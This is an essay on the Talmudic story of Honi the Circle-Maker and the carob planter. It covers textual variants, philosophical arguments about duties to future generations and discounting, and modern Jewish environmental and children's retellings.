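# Honi the Circle-Maker, the carob tree and the seventy-year sleep

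## The story as the Babylonian Talmud tells it

In a short story in the Babylonian Talmud (Taanit 23a), a holy man named Honi questions a stranger who is planting a carob tree that will fruit only in seventy years. The stranger answers that he plants for his descendants as his ancestors planted for him. Honi then sleeps for seventy years and wakes to find that nobody believes he is Honi. Writers on what people owe to later generations cite the planter's answer, which bears on longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority.

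The Babylonian Talmud is the larger of the two Talmuds, which are collections of rabbinic law and story. In the earlier Jerusalem Talmud, from the Land of Israel, the story of Honi's sleep has no carob tree and ends happily. People who quote the Babylonian version often stop before the end. For example, Sefaria's *Planting and Providing for Future Generations*, a sheet of texts for teaching, stops at the planter's answer, before Honi sits down to eat.

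### The man in the circle

Honi the Circle-Maker lived in the first century BCE. The historian Josephus, who calls him Onias, describes him as a righteous man whose prayer once ended a drought. The nickname comes from the rabbis' story about that prayer, which the Talmud tells just before the carob tale. Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, has both stories in the original with an English translation.

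Most of Adar, a month at the end of winter, has gone by without rain, and the people ask Honi to pray. He prays and nothing falls. So he draws a circle in the dust, stands inside it and swears by God's name that he will not move until God has mercy on his children. A drizzle starts. His students tell him it looks like just enough rain to release him from his oath, and Honi complains to God that he asked for rain to fill cisterns, ditches and caves. The rain then falls in drops as big as the mouth of a barrel. He complains again that he wanted rain of "benevolence, blessing, and generosity". That rain comes, but it lasts so long that the people have to climb the Temple Mount to escape the water, and Honi has to lay his hands on a bull and pray for it to stop.

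Shimon ben Shetach, the leading sage of the day, then sends Honi a message. He says he would have ostracised anyone else, but asks what he can do with Honi, who nags God as a son nags his father. The son asks for a hot bath, then cold water, then nuts, almonds, peaches and pomegranates, and his father gives him all of them. Yonatan Feintuch, in *Choni’s Long Sleep, and Chasidic Stories About Dreams (1)*, uses this comparison to explain how Honi behaves in the next story, since a man who gets fruit by asking for it has never needed to plant any.

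My Jewish Learning's *Taanit 23* describes Honi as a wonder-worker, not a rabbi, whose behaviour the rabbis could not stand. The Babylonian storytellers seem to have made him more like themselves. Sefaria's *Slumber, Solitude, and the Strange Death of Honi the Circle Maker* compares later versions of the rain story with an older one in the Mishnah, the law collection of about 200 CE on which both Talmuds comment. In the Mishnah, Honi complains about the rain unprompted, whereas in the Babylonian retelling he has students who call him "Rabbi", and by the time he falls asleep he is a full-fledged scholar.

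### The sleep

The Talmud tells the story in the name of Rabbi Yohanan. He begins by saying that Honi was troubled all his life by Psalm 126:1, "When the Lord restored those who returned to Zion we were like dreamers." Honi asks how anyone could dream for seventy years.

The verse doesn't give a number of years. Seventy comes from the Babylonian exile, and All Daf's *Zichru Daf Simanim* explains that the medieval commentator Rashi takes the verse to refer to that exile. Jeffrey Rubenstein, in *The Land of Truth* (2018), counts the years from 586 BCE, when the Babylonians destroyed the First Temple and deported much of the population, to a return in 516 BCE. The returning exiles meant that coming home felt like a dream, but Honi, whom Rubenstein calls literal-minded, thinks they had been asleep.

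One day Honi sees an unnamed man planting a carob, an evergreen with sweet edible pods, and asks how many years it will take to bear fruit. The man says seventy. Honi asks whether it is obvious to him that he will live another seventy years. The man answers that he found carob trees in the world when he came into it, and says, "Just as my ancestors planted for me, so I plant for my offspring."

Honi makes no reply. He sits down, eats some bread and falls asleep. A cliff (or a mound of earth, in Rubenstein's translation) forms around him and hides him from sight, and he sleeps for seventy years.

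When Honi gets up, he sees a man gathering carobs from the tree and asks him whether he planted it. The man replies that he is the planter's grandson. Honi concludes that he has slept for seventy years, and he notices that his donkey has herds of offspring.

He goes home and asks whether the son of Honi the Circle-Maker is still alive. The household tells him that the son is dead but there is a grandson. He says that he is Honi, and they do not believe him. He then goes to the study house, where rabbinic scholars met to study and argue, and overhears them saying that their traditions are as clear as in the years of Honi the Circle-Maker, who used to walk in and resolve any difficulty the scholars had. "I am he," he tells them. They do not believe him either, and they do not pay him the respect he is due. Honi is crushed, prays for mercy and dies.

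The story ends with a comment by Rava, a fourth-century Babylonian sage, that this is why people say "either companionship or death". The Aramaic proverb is four words long and rhymes. Sefaria's English translation adds the explanation that a person without friends is better off dead. The Talmud then turns to Abba Hilkiah, the son of Honi's son, to whom the rabbis send messengers whenever they need rain.

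### A verse around a tree

Rubenstein divides the tale into a frame story and an inner story. In the frame, Honi fails to understand a verse, sleeps for seventy years and then understands it. In the inner story, a man plants a carob tree, Honi doubts the sense of planting it, and the man's grandson eats from it. Feintuch, who follows this analysis, points out that each story could stand alone with small additions. When they are combined, the sleep keeps Honi alive long enough to see the fruit, and he learns from the fruit how long he has slept.

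Rubenstein argues that the redactors, the editors who gave the Talmud its form, put the tale together from separate sources. His best-known evidence is what Honi says when he wakes. The inner story leads up to an admission, because Honi doubted the planter and now sees the planter's grandson with carobs in his hands. Rubenstein suggests that a reader expects Honi to say how crucial it is to provide for the generations to come. Honi instead draws a conclusion about sleep, which answers the verse but does not address the planting. Feintuch calls this a "wrinkle", the kind of rough seam that composite stories tend to have, and reports that Rubenstein lists several more in an earlier book, *Stories of the Babylonian Talmud* (2010).

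On its own, the silence is fairly weak evidence. A single author could write a man who misses the point, and Rubenstein himself allows that Honi's education may remain incomplete, or that the storyteller wants the audience to work out the moral. Feintuch attributes the silence to Honi's character, since in the rain story he relies on miracles and lives from one moment to the next.

The parts of the story also appear separately in other texts, which makes the case much stronger. The Jerusalem Talmud has the seventy-year sleep and the verse, but no planter. Kohelet Rabba, a rabbinic commentary on Ecclesiastes, has an old man who plants for those after him and takes a basket of figs to a king, but nobody falls asleep. Rava's proverb appears again at Bava Batra 16b, in a discussion of Job. It fits Job rather better than Honi, who, as Rubenstein observes, suffers in the study house more from a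 lack of respect than from a lack of friends. A very similar telling of Honi's sleep in Midrash Tehillim, a commentary on the Psalms, ends with a form of the proverb that names Job: "Either companions like Job's companions or death."

Which part came last is harder to settle. Rubenstein suggests that the opening with the verse "Rabbinized" a folktale that had little distinctly Jewish about it. This fits the planter and the long sleep as folklore. But the sleep and the verse already appear together in the Jerusalem Talmud, so if the Babylonian storytellers started from a similar version, as Feintuch thinks, the tree came last.

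Whoever joined the two stories had an ear for wordplay. The Aramaic word for "sleep", *sheinta*, sounds like *meshunita*, the word for what closes round the sleeper. The literary scholar Yona Fraenkel, whose reading Feintuch reports, hears another pun in the planting scene, where *nata* (planted) and *ta'in* (bears fruit) have the same three consonants in a different order. The stories also share a theme. Rubenstein compares the planter with the Jews deported to Babylonia, who kept up their traditions for seventy years so that their descendants would have something to go back to. Honi doesn't make this comparison, but a redactor who put this verse next to this tree may well have had it in mind.

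### The printed page and the Oxford manuscript

The retelling above follows the printed text. Feintuch translates instead from a manuscript known as Oxford 23, and the wording differs at several points.

| Point in the story | Printed text | Oxford 23, in Feintuch's translation |
|---|---|---|
| Honi and the planter | Two questions; the planter supplies the figure of seventy years | One question; Honi already knows the figure |
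| Honi to the man picking carobs | Asks if he planted the tree | Asks if he knows who planted it |
| The man's answer | "I am his son's son" | "My father's father" |
| Honi's conclusion | He has slept for seventy years | One can indeed spend seventy years in a dream |
| The donkey's offspring | Present | Absent |
| Speaker of the proverb | Rava | Rabba |

The donkey is the clearest case. A second lesson based on Oxford 23, Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Aggadot of the Elderly Planters (Part I) Choni and the Dreamers*, also has no donkey, and neither does Rubenstein's translation. In the printed line on Sefaria, bracketed letters in the Aramaic make the animal female, while the English beside it has the donkey siring the herds. The plot doesn't need the line, because the grandson has already told Honi how much time has passed.

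dafyomi.co.il's *Choni ha'Me'agel's Seventy-Year Slumber* argues that Honi's question about the verse makes no sense if he meant it literally. It draws instead on a traditional interpretation from the Vilna Gaon, the eighteenth-century Lithuanian scholar, and another commentary. In their reading, the seventy years are an average lifetime, and the sleep is a life wasted on material things. The donkey (*chamor*) stands for materialism (*chomer*), and its herds show how such a life takes hold of a person. The reading is ingenious, but its last step depends on a sentence that Oxford 23 seems not to contain.

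The two lessons cite the same manuscript but disagree on the number of questions. Yeshivat Har Etzion's has two, as in the printed text, while Feintuch's has one. The manuscript probably has one, since Rubenstein's translation does too, and a translator who knows the printed text well could more easily reproduce its two questions by mistake than accidentally merge two into one.

The difference changes Honi slightly. In the printed text, he asks how long a carob takes to bear fruit, gets an answer, and then sees a difficulty. In the version with one question, he already knows how slow a carob is and wants to know why the man is planting one.

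A more important difference is what Honi says on waking. In the printed text he concludes that he has slept for seventy years, and the reader has to connect this to the psalm. In the manuscript he says that seventy years can pass in a dream, answering his opening doubt in almost the same words. He doesn't mention planting in either version, so Rubenstein's point about that silence applies to both. Honi's opening words are also in doubt, as Moshe Simon-Shoshan argues in *You can’t go home again* (2021) that the printed editions have corrupted them.

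### Why seventy years

Real carob trees bear fruit much sooner than the one in the story. In good conditions, a tree starts to crop three or four years after budding, a form of grafting, and on poor soil it may take up to eight. Full yields come at twenty to twenty-five years. Most carobs are either male or female, and male trees never fruit. Ungrafted seedlings take longer, but nowhere near ten times as long. A planter in early middle age could reasonably expect to eat from his own tree, and could have answered yes when Honi asked whether he would live to see it bear.

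The storyteller took the carob's seventy years from existing rabbinic lore. Another passage of the Babylonian Talmud, Bekhorot 8a, matches the gestation periods of animals with the time that various trees take to produce fruit. It pairs the viper, which it says carries its young for seventy years, with the carob, which it says takes seventy years from planting to ripe fruit. No viper carries its young that long, so the passage can hardly be a record of how real carobs grew. The storyteller already had a seventy-year exile and a seventy-year sleep, and very likely brought the planter into Honi's story because the carob shared that number.

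In its commentary on the tale, Israel National News' *Carob tree* links the seventy years to Psalm 90:10, which gives seventy years as the length of a human life. No adult who plants a tree that takes that long to bear can expect to eat its fruit, so the planter must give Honi a reason other than the selfish one he is looking for. When Honi wakes after seventy years, his son has died, and the scholars who still quote him are too young to recognize him.

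## The planter's answer as an argument about later generations

The planter gives Honi a short answer, which can be set out as an argument:

1. I found carob trees in the world.
2. My ancestors planted them for me.
3. So I plant for my children.

The last line doesn't follow from the other two. A man could accept that his ancestors planted trees for him, eat the carobs all his life and plant nothing, without contradicting himself. The planter explains why he is planting but doesn't say that he *should*. To establish a duty, the argument needs the further premise that people who have benefited from earlier generations ought to provide a similar benefit for later ones.

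That premise is forward reciprocity, which Corvino (2022), in *Why we need future generations*, calls "descending" indirect reciprocity and treats as one response to what philosophers call the non-reciprocity problem. In ordinary reciprocity, two people help each other. Someone born seventy years from now can do nothing for the planter, so by that standard he owes that person nothing and can use up whatever he likes without fear of punishment. Forward reciprocity avoids the problem by directing the repayment to a third party, and much of the debate about it concerns whether a debt to one person can be repaid to another.

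### Other planters and their reasons

A midrash (a rabbinic commentary that expands on a biblical text) on Leviticus 19:23 makes nearly the same argument and supplies the missing premise. In Sefaria's *Midrash Tanchuma, Kedoshim.8*, God tells the Israelites that they will find the land full of good things but must not settle down without planting. They found trees that others had planted, so they are to plant for their children. The obligation to plant comes from God's command, which applies even to an old man who asks why he should toil for others when he will die tomorrow.

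The people who planted the trees are different too. JTS's *The Command to Plant Trees* connects the passage with the conquest of Canaan, so the "others" were presumably Canaanites, who had no wish to provide for the people displacing them. The Israelites are eating from trees they did not plant, but gratitude can hardly be their reason for planting more.

The midrash also contains a gloomier view of why people plant. The Hebrew word for "eternity" in Ecclesiastes 3:11 can also suggest "hidden", and the rabbis infer from this that God hides the day of death because otherwise nobody would build or plant. The carob planter is a counterexample, since he knows roughly when the fruit will come and plants anyway. At the end of the passage, God offers himself as a model because he planted a garden in Eden although he needs no fruit. Even someone who had inherited nothing would have this reason to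 plant.

The old man with the figs in Kohelet Rabba hopes to eat the fruit himself. He is a hundred years old and digging holes near Tiberias when the Roman emperor Hadrian asks whether he expects to eat from his trees. "If I merit, I will eat," he replies in the translation on hebrewbible.app, and if not, he will toil for his children as his ancestors toiled for him. Forward reciprocity is therefore only his fallback. He does live to eat the figs, and Hadrian fills his basket with coins. Figs come quickly (within three years in Midrash Tanchuma's version), so even a completely selfish old man might think the digging worth a try. The carob's seventy-year wait rules out that selfish motive, which makes the Talmud's planter a better test of whether anyone has reason to plant for others.

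Kohelet Rabba attaches the story to Ecclesiastes 2:20, where the speaker despairs of all his work. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *The Story of the Old Man Planting* traces this despair to the preceding verses, where he complains that he must leave everything to an heir who may be a fool. In the midrash he reconsiders and decides to toil for others, as others toiled for him. His decision to work no longer depends on whether his heir is a fool.

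Another collection, Leviticus Rabba, opens the story differently (25:5). Hadrian taunts the old man that he could be resting now if he had worked harder when he was young. The man answers that he toiled then and toils now, and that God has done as he pleased. A lecture from Yeshivat Har Etzion suggests that labour has a value here apart from its results, which would be a reason to plant even if nobody ever ate the fruit. But this version probably mentions the ancestors too, because the lecture skips lines that resemble Kohelet Rabba, and in Ynetnews's retelling of Leviticus Rabba the old man goes on to give the answer about his forefathers and his sons.

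### A gift that nobody asked for

Corvino tests the missing premise with an example about lunch. Suppose a man invites you to lunch and reasonably expects you to invite him back, but a few days later he has to flee the city for good. Corvino thinks you do not then owe lunch to a random stranger, and cites the political philosopher Brian Barry on the same point. The planter seems to owe even less than the lunch guest, because the guest could have declined the invitation, while nobody could ask the planter before he was born whether he wanted carob trees.

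Corvino also doubts that most of what people inherit was a gift. The builders of the first railways wanted railways for themselves, and the lines happened to outlast them. People who receive something that merely "arrives" in this way have less reason to feel that they owe anyone for it.

Carobs do better than railways here, at least in the story. With seventy years to wait for fruit, the people who planted the trees that the planter found must have meant them for somebody else. (Real carobs, which bear much sooner, are more like the railways.)

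The lunch example also has a reasonable reply. A lunch is a single favour, but the supply of carobs in the story depends on a practice in which each generation plants for the next and gets nothing back from it. Someone who picks the fruit and never plants is taking advantage of everyone who kept the practice going. The complaint against him is unfairness rather than ingratitude, and it doesn't matter that he never asked for the trees, because he chose to eat from them. The argument therefore probably holds for carobs, but it works less well for things nobody can decline, such as a native language.

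An appeal to fairness won't persuade a selfish person, though. In another of Corvino's examples, a grandmother threatens to disinherit a daughter who is wasting money that should reach the granddaughter. The threat works only while the grandmother is alive and still has the money, so the planter's ancestors can't threaten him with anything.

Corvino therefore defends a direct form of reciprocity, in which people not yet born already benefit the living. Companies pay for research because they expect customers for decades to come, and governments borrow because they expect later taxpayers. If everyone learned that no more children would be born, investors would spend their capital instead of using it to employ people. Likewise, a half-grown carob orchard has a price today because a buyer expects somebody to eat the fruit. This would have answered Honi on his own terms, since a man who can sell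 a tree after ten years needn't live seventy to profit from it.

But Corvino's argument gives this man little reason to plant. Living people benefit from a general expectation that later people will exist and be reasonably well off, and one carob makes no noticeable difference to that expectation. A selfish man could enjoy the benefits and leave the planting to his neighbours. The argument works better when applied to what a whole society has reason to do.

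### Generations that inherited nothing

Somebody must have planted the first carob without having found any, and forward reciprocity can't explain why. People who inherit damage are a bigger problem for the theory. Corvino points out that if each generation owes only what it received, a generation that inherits "a world on fire" has no duty to leave anything better, and the neglect passes from one generation to the next.

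The American philosopher John Rawls offers a way round this. He asked which principles of justice people would choose if they did not know their own place in society, including which generation they belonged to. *The role of previous generations in the just savings principle* (Pontin 2019) traces how his answer about saving for the future changed. In 1971 Rawls disregarded whether earlier generations had saved, because nobody can now affect that. He assumed that people would save because they care about their descendants, as fathers care about their sons. Critics, including the philosopher Jane English, argued that he did not need this appeal to sentiment. In his revised version of 1978, people choose a savings principle on the condition that they "must want all previous generations to have followed it".

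Under this principle, the planter can say that he would have wanted his ancestors to plant for him, whether or not they did. A man in a treeless country can therefore give the same answer. Pontin accepts that the principle still holds for people who received a bad inheritance, and adds that those whose predecessors squandered what they had may need to save more than they otherwise would.

Barry criticized the revision. He argued that nothing we do can make people in the past better off, so it is absurd to call our relations with them just or unjust. That is true, but it doesn't count against the planter's reasoning, because he is not trying to benefit his ancestors. Their planting gives him a reason to plant a tree for his descendants.

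Pontin's own case for the revised principle has a different weakness. Pontin prefers the principle partly because past people are definite and left evidence, whereas we can't be sure what future people will need or even whether they will exist. This is an advantage if the duty is to match what earlier generations actually saved. But the version that still works if earlier generations behaved badly depends on what they *ought* to have saved, which historical records can't establish.

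### How much, and for whose children

The planter found carob trees in the world and, as far as the story goes, plants one. It is hard to say whether that is enough. Replacing every tree that dies keeps the number of trees steady, but a growing population has fewer carobs per person. The modern commentators on the Leviticus midrash set different standards. JTS asks people to leave the land's resources undepleted, while the Steinsaltz Center, in *For the Sake of Subsequent Generations*, asks them to improve the world they received. Corvino, whose argument appeals to self-interest, asks only that later people have enough to carry on the projects the living have begun.

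People also usually inherit a mixture of good and bad. Pontin discusses a lawsuit in which young Americans accused their government of denying them climate protections that earlier generations had enjoyed. Coal damaged their climate but also helped make their country rich, and Pontin finds it hard to say whether the wealth should offset the damage.

Saving for the future can also hurt people who are poor now. In Victorian England, a landowner's lawsuit led Birmingham to purify its sewage, which cleaned up the river Tame. Pontin quotes Leslie Rosenthal, a historian of the litigation, who would have accepted lower welfare today if that could have improved the conditions of the Victorian urban poor. The planter avoids this problem because planting a sapling takes very little from him.

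The planter plants for his own descendants, and his grandson picks the fruit. Read literally, his answer gives him no reason to plant for his neighbour's grandchildren. But his ancestors probably did not plant every carob he found. If he owes something for all of them, he owes it partly to strangers, and it would be odd to insist that only his family may benefit. The speaker in Kohelet Rabba is less restrictive, since he says that "others" toiled for him and that he toils for "others".

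Makoff and Read (2016), in *Beyond Just Justice*, would begin with care instead of debt. They argue that philosophers' ideas of justice come from sharing things out among people who live at the same time, or from contracts between them, and so fit badly when earlier people create the conditions in which later people live. They want readers to think of future generations as who we will become, not as a separate group elsewhere in time. They offer care as "complementary and partly substitutive", so justice keeps some role, for example in dividing the cost of pensions.

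If the planter acts out of care, the objections about gifts and bad ancestors are easy to answer. Parents don't usually feed a child to pay off a debt, and people whose own parents neglected them can still be good parents. On this view "for my children" is reason enough to plant, and the planter's ancestors at most set him an example. It is harder to explain concern for strangers this way, since people care most readily about their own families. Makoff and Read reject the philosopher Michael Slote's view that obligations to people closer in time are always stronger, and think that future people should sometimes come first, which is more than the planter claims.

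### What the fruit is worth today

Economists often compare costs now with benefits later by discounting, which means counting a future benefit for less than an equal present one, by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. A benefit of *F* units that arrives in *t* years, at a yearly rate *r*, counts today as *F* / (1 + *r*)^*t*. For 100 units of fruit:

| Yearly rate | Due in 3 years, like the old man's figs | Due in 70 years, like the carobs | Due in 700 years |
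|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.1 | 49.8 | 0.09 |
| 3% | 91.5 | 12.6 | 0.0000001 |
| 6% | 84.0 | 1.7 | practically nothing |

The discount rate hardly matters for the figs, but it can determine whether the carob is worth planting. Suppose that planting takes effort worth 10 units today. The tree is then worth planting at 1% or 3% but not at 6%, although the harvest and the people who eat it are the same in every case.

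Whether the planter's reason conflicts with discounting depends on why someone discounts. One possible reason is that later benefits matter less simply because they are later, which is hard to reconcile with his answer. If his ancestors had discounted at 6% for that reason, they might well have left him no carobs, and by Rawls's revised test he should avoid a principle he would not have wanted them to follow.

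The planter's answer is compatible with other reasons for discounting. The tree may die before it fruits, or his descendants may be so rich that they hardly need carobs. (Makoff and Read dispute the common assumption that later generations will be richer.) A grateful man could consider these reasons and decide to plant something else.

The planter doesn't weigh the fruit against his effort, so his answer doesn't support any particular discount rate, including zero. Someone who believes he owes a tree will plant it without working out its present value, much as people repay a loan without first asking whether the lender will enjoy the money. His answer does count against discounting the fruit merely because it comes late, at a rate high enough to stop people planting.

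### Gratitude and longtermism

Longtermists give a different argument for concern about later people. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2025), the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that if humanity lasts even as long as a typical mammal species, future people will vastly outnumber those alive today. They count a benefit equally whoever receives it and whenever it arrives. They then argue that some actions today, such as reducing the risk of human extinction, have a small chance of affecting nearly all of those future lives. Multiplying that small chance by the enormous number of lives gives a large expected benefit. They conclude that in the most important decisions, such as how to spend charitable money, the best options are those that are best for the far future.

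This is a claim about which options are best, and they argue separately that people have a duty to choose them, because so much is at stake and people can help with only a modest sacrifice and without violating anyone's rights. Critics reply that nobody can foresee the effects of an action over such long periods, or that it is unreasonable to let tiny probabilities of huge benefits outweigh everything else. Neither objection applies to the planter, who knows that a carob bears fruit and roughly when it will.

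Greaves and MacAskill's argument does not depend on what earlier people did, so it applies equally to a generation that inherited nothing. It also gives a stranger's descendants the same weight as one's own. It is far more demanding than the planter's, because people must compare everything they could do for the future, whereas the planter only has to do his share.

The planter's argument and longtermism concern time spans that barely overlap. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that the far future begins about a hundred years after a decision, so the carob harvest, seventy years after planting, falls in the near future. A 1% annual discount rate leaves the planter's fruit with half its value, but it leaves a benefit seven hundred years away with less than a thousandth. Longtermism therefore needs the discount rate for lateness alone to be very close to zero, while the planter's argument does not.

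Forward reciprocity can reach the distant future if every generation repeats it. The planter's grandson plants a carob, his own grandson does the same, and nobody has to think more than seventy years ahead. But one generation that eats and doesn't plant can end the practice. The planter also takes for granted that there will be descendants. If there were none, he would have nobody to plant for and would wrong no one by leaving the ground bare. Greaves and MacAskill start from a theory of value on which the absence of all those future people would itself be an enormous loss.

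## How modern writers retell and use the story

Most modern retellings come from Jewish environmental and educational writers, often for Tu Bishvat, the winter holiday that marks the new year of the trees. In *How Jewish Is Jewish Environmentalism?* (2015), the economist and rabbi Julian Sinclair calls the tale arguably the most frequently cited source in Jewish environmentalism. But a story in which a man prays to die is awkward for a tree-planting holiday, and nearly everyone who retells it cuts or changes something.

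### An essay that objects to the cut

Jewish Eco Seminars' *Intergenerational Life* is an essay about climate change that tells the whole story. It has no byline, but Sinclair, who also goes by Yedidya (OLAM, *Rabbi Yedidya Sinclair*), very probably wrote it, because it shares several details with his signed 2015 article. In both, Honi has a sandwich, and both contain the same joke about a man who hears about slow-growing fruit and reaches for fast food, and the same complaint about environmentalists who stop the story early.

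The essay mainly criticizes impatience. Its author writes that economists generally discount the future at 6% a year, and thinks this both reflects and worsens people's indifference to future damage. Many economists who work on climate change use much lower rates. The author contrasts this indifference with Judaism as "a multi-generational project", but knows of no source in Jewish law that obliges people to conserve nature for later generations. In the author's view, the rabbis never imagined that people could consume enough to endanger the natural systems that support life. The essay therefore relies on two stories, the midrash on Leviticus and the tale of Honi.

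*Bal tashchit*, the obvious candidate for a legal source, is a biblical ban on cutting down fruit trees during a siege, which later authorities extended to wasteful destruction in general. Price (2021), in *When Judaism Meets Global Warming*, points out that the next verse allows the besiegers to cut down trees that bear no fruit. Even the wider ban only forbids waste, so it would stop someone from chopping down the planter's carob for no reason but wouldn't require anyone to plant one.

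According to the essay, environmentalists usually end the story when Honi wakes and works out how long he has slept. The author continues to the end and draws a broader lesson, that raising a family, teaching students and returning to Zion can also take longer than a lifetime. Honi, a "master of the now", can't grasp this. The lesson is rather gentle for a scene in which Honi dies because nobody believes him. Sinclair's reading in the 2015 article is harsher. Honi finds his education "less uplifting than distressing" because he learns that other people will take his place. Sinclair calls the environmental reading impoverished, though not false.

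The 2015 article also describes the story as usually cut earlier, before Honi eats. Both cuts are easy to find. *Humanity's Relationship to Nature* (Ratner, 2012), a source sheet for an association of Conservative rabbis, ends the English quotation at the planter's answer. JTA's *Meet Talmudic Environmentalist Honi the Circle-Maker* continues until Honi meets the grandson, but leaves out the planter's answer. Its headline calls Honi an environmentalist, though he is the one who doubts the planter.

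Price defends the short version, saying that the planter's part "can and often does stand alone". That fits Rubenstein's view that the planting scene began as a separate story, but he ends that story with the grandson and the fruit. A retelling that stops at the planter's answer also omits the harvest, so readers don't learn whether his descendants got their carobs.

### The planter and the economists

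*Your Environmental Talmud Learning of the Day*, a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, ends the tale at the planter's answer and uses it to argue against discounting. Jonathan Zasloff, who teaches environmental law, almost certainly wrote the post. It refers to an argument from a few months earlier that religion is not economics, and Zasloff's *How Religion and Environmentalism Can Mix Productively* (2009) had argued on the same blog that religious traditions can offer theories of value quite unlike the economics that dominates policy debates.

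Zasloff imagines Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who defends cost-benefit analysis, or the economist Larry Summers interrupting the scene. Either man would tell the planter that he is being irrational and should put a cent in an interest-bearing account, so that his grandchildren will have more money to spend as they like.

This is a better objection than the post allows. At 6% interest, a cent grows to about 59 cents in seventy years. Suppose again that planting takes effort worth 10 units and produces 100 units of fruit. If the planter could earn 10 units with the same effort and invest them at 6%, his grandchildren would have about 590 units instead of 100. An economist who recommends this isn't asking him to care less about them. (At 3% they would have only about 79 units, so he should plant the tree.)

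Zasloff replies that "the earth is different" because people hold it in trust for their descendants. That argument is persuasive for things that money can't replace, such as a stable climate, but much less so for a single carob tree, as long as other people plant enough carobs for the grandchildren to buy the fruit.

In Zasloff's own translation, the planter says he is "full of the carob from this tree", where he usually says that he found carob trees in the world. The change is helpful because it makes it clear that he has accepted what his ancestors left him.

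The post then suggests that to "sleep and dream" for seventy years is to prepare and plan for the future. This doesn't fit the story, in which only the planter prepares for the future. Honi falls asleep without preparing anything, and when he wakes he can't prove who he is.

### Honi as the planter

*Home Shalom Monday Message #15* (Reuben and Ackerman, 2020), a Jewish Journal column for a programme that promotes healthy relationships, has Honi himself plant the trees. He is very old, and a villager asks whether he knows that carobs take seventy years to produce fruit. Honi smiles and gives the answer the planter gives in the traditional story. He doesn't fall asleep, and the column ends with a call for readers to be like him.

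In the column, the famous holy man is right from the start, which makes the tale much easier to use but removes the doubt that led him to ask his question. The column also presents him as a model of patience, even though it keeps the story in which he refuses to leave his circle until God sends rain.

Phillis Gershator's children's book *Honi's Circle of Trees*, first published in 1979 under another title, had Honi planting carobs before the column did. He takes a nap, wakes seventy years later with a long white beard, and finds that nobody believes he is Honi. He stands in his circle and asks God why he has lived beyond his time. Then he realizes that God has let him see his own trees bear fruit, and he is overjoyed.

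Gershator keeps the disbelief that most retellings leave out. The ending is happy because her Honi planted the carobs himself and can see that his work mattered. In the Talmud someone else planted the tree, so Honi learns from its fruit only how long he has been asleep.

Some writers credit Honi with the planter's lesson without changing the plot. In *Rousseau's Social Contract and the Carob Tree*, Spokoiny has Honi ask the questions and an old man answer them, but then refers to what Honi "wanted to teach us" with the parable. The slip is easy to make because the planter has no name.

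### Honi borrows a shovel

Sefaria's teaching sheet for children, *Exploring themes of Responsibility in Honi HaMagel*, puts two versions of the tale side by side. The first is the Talmud's text, cut off after Honi notices his donkey's offspring. In the second, Honi wakes in the shade of a carob tree, picks a fruit and eats it. A man tells Honi that his own grandfather planted the tree, that he and his parents planted more, and that his children are now beginning to plant their own. Honi asks to borrow a shovel and plants trees too.

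This adds the change of heart that Rubenstein expects but the Talmud leaves out. It is also a neat example of forward reciprocity, since Honi eats from a tree that somebody else planted and then plants for others, with four generations of one family as his model.

The sheet includes a question about the major differences between the two versions. Pupils can't find the biggest one because their copy of the Talmud's text stops before Honi goes home. They could reasonably conclude that both stories end well.

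In other retellings, Honi reforms in different ways. Kaiserman's *The Story of Honi and the Carob Tree*, written for children at a New York synagogue, makes him openly selfish. When the people beg him to pray for rain, he replies that he has plenty of food in his cabinet. He meets an elderly woman planting a carob, learns to think of others and helps plant more trees, without ever falling asleep. In *Tu Bishvat*, a holiday web page on a University of Alberta site, he does fall asleep, and when he wakes he tells the planter's grandson that his grandfather was a good, wise man.

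These endings make sense for young children, who might not enjoy hearing that Honi asks God to let him die. They also make the lesson far more comfortable, because in all three Honi only has to admit that the planter was right for things to turn out well. That admission probably wouldn't have helped the Talmud's Honi in the study house, where the scholars doubt that he is Honi.

### Who counts as a descendant

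Small changes of wording can widen the planter's argument. In Spokoiny's version, the planter found "a fruitful world" instead of carob trees, and Ritualwell's *Talmud Ta'anit 23a* has the same phrase. Spokoiny, who runs a network of Jewish charitable funders, applies the story to climate change, student loans, falling pay for young graduates and the American budget deficit. The original wording supports this less well, because much of what makes a world fruitful, like Corvino's railways, is a by-product.

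A rabbi's column in the New York Jewish Week (online at JTA) reverses the argument. The rabbi compares a synagogue's older members to the people who planted the carobs, and asks younger members to honour them and look after those who can't leave home. This is closer to ordinary reciprocity, since some of the planters are still alive to be thanked. The column also mentions planting for the generations to come.

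Kveller's *The Carob Tree Is My Favorite Jewish Story* describes being reminded of the tale by a podcast about the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, in which striking writers said they wanted to leave a better industry to those who came after them. In the essay's version, Honi meets a woman, and the story ends with her answer that she plants for her grandchildren because her grandparents planted for her.

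The author worries that older people without biological children may see no place for themselves in this story. The essay mentions LGBTQ elders, who faced greater obstacles to having families, as well as people with fertility problems and people whose children have died. It argues that what they pass on matters just as much, and that everyone loses if they feel irrelevant and stop trying.

The worry has a basis in the text, since the Talmud's planter says he is planting for his own offspring. Some readers like the tale for that reason. Rabbi Alex Freedman is touched that the person who benefits from the tree is "not a stranger but family". The strikers suit Kveller's purpose better than the planter does, because they were protecting a profession whose next members need not be their own children.

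Another English version of the tale avoids the difficulty. In it, a very old man plants an acorn and says simply that he is doing it for those who come after him. With an acorn instead of a carob, the story loses the link between the carob's seventy years and Honi's sleep, but it includes people with no descendants.

The Talmud's own ending would also have supported Kveller's argument. Honi has a living grandson, but he hears his learning praised by scholars in the study house, and nothing in the story identifies them as his relatives. His teaching has survived outside his family, which shows that a legacy doesn't require children. The example is hardly cheerful, though, since the same scholars refuse to believe that he is Honi.

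### Longtermist writing hardly uses the tale

There is little sign that longtermists use the tale, although it would seem to suit them. It is most likely to appear where Jewish writers discuss long-term thinking, but two obvious examples leave it out. Rabbi Geoffrey Mitelman's column in The Wisdom Daily introduces MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* and asks how to balance the needs of present and future people. Its texts come from Deuteronomy, including the rule that children must not die for their parents' crimes. In *Looking to the Past for a Glimpse into Judaism’s Future*, Wallach argues that long-term thinking is at heart a Jewish idea. He discusses Passover, the High Holidays and the empty picture frames that the Wallach family keeps on its mantelpiece for future generations, but does not mention Honi.

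Timing may explain both omissions. Mitelman was writing about that week's Torah reading and Wallach about the Jewish new year, but people usually tell Honi's story for Tu Bishvat.

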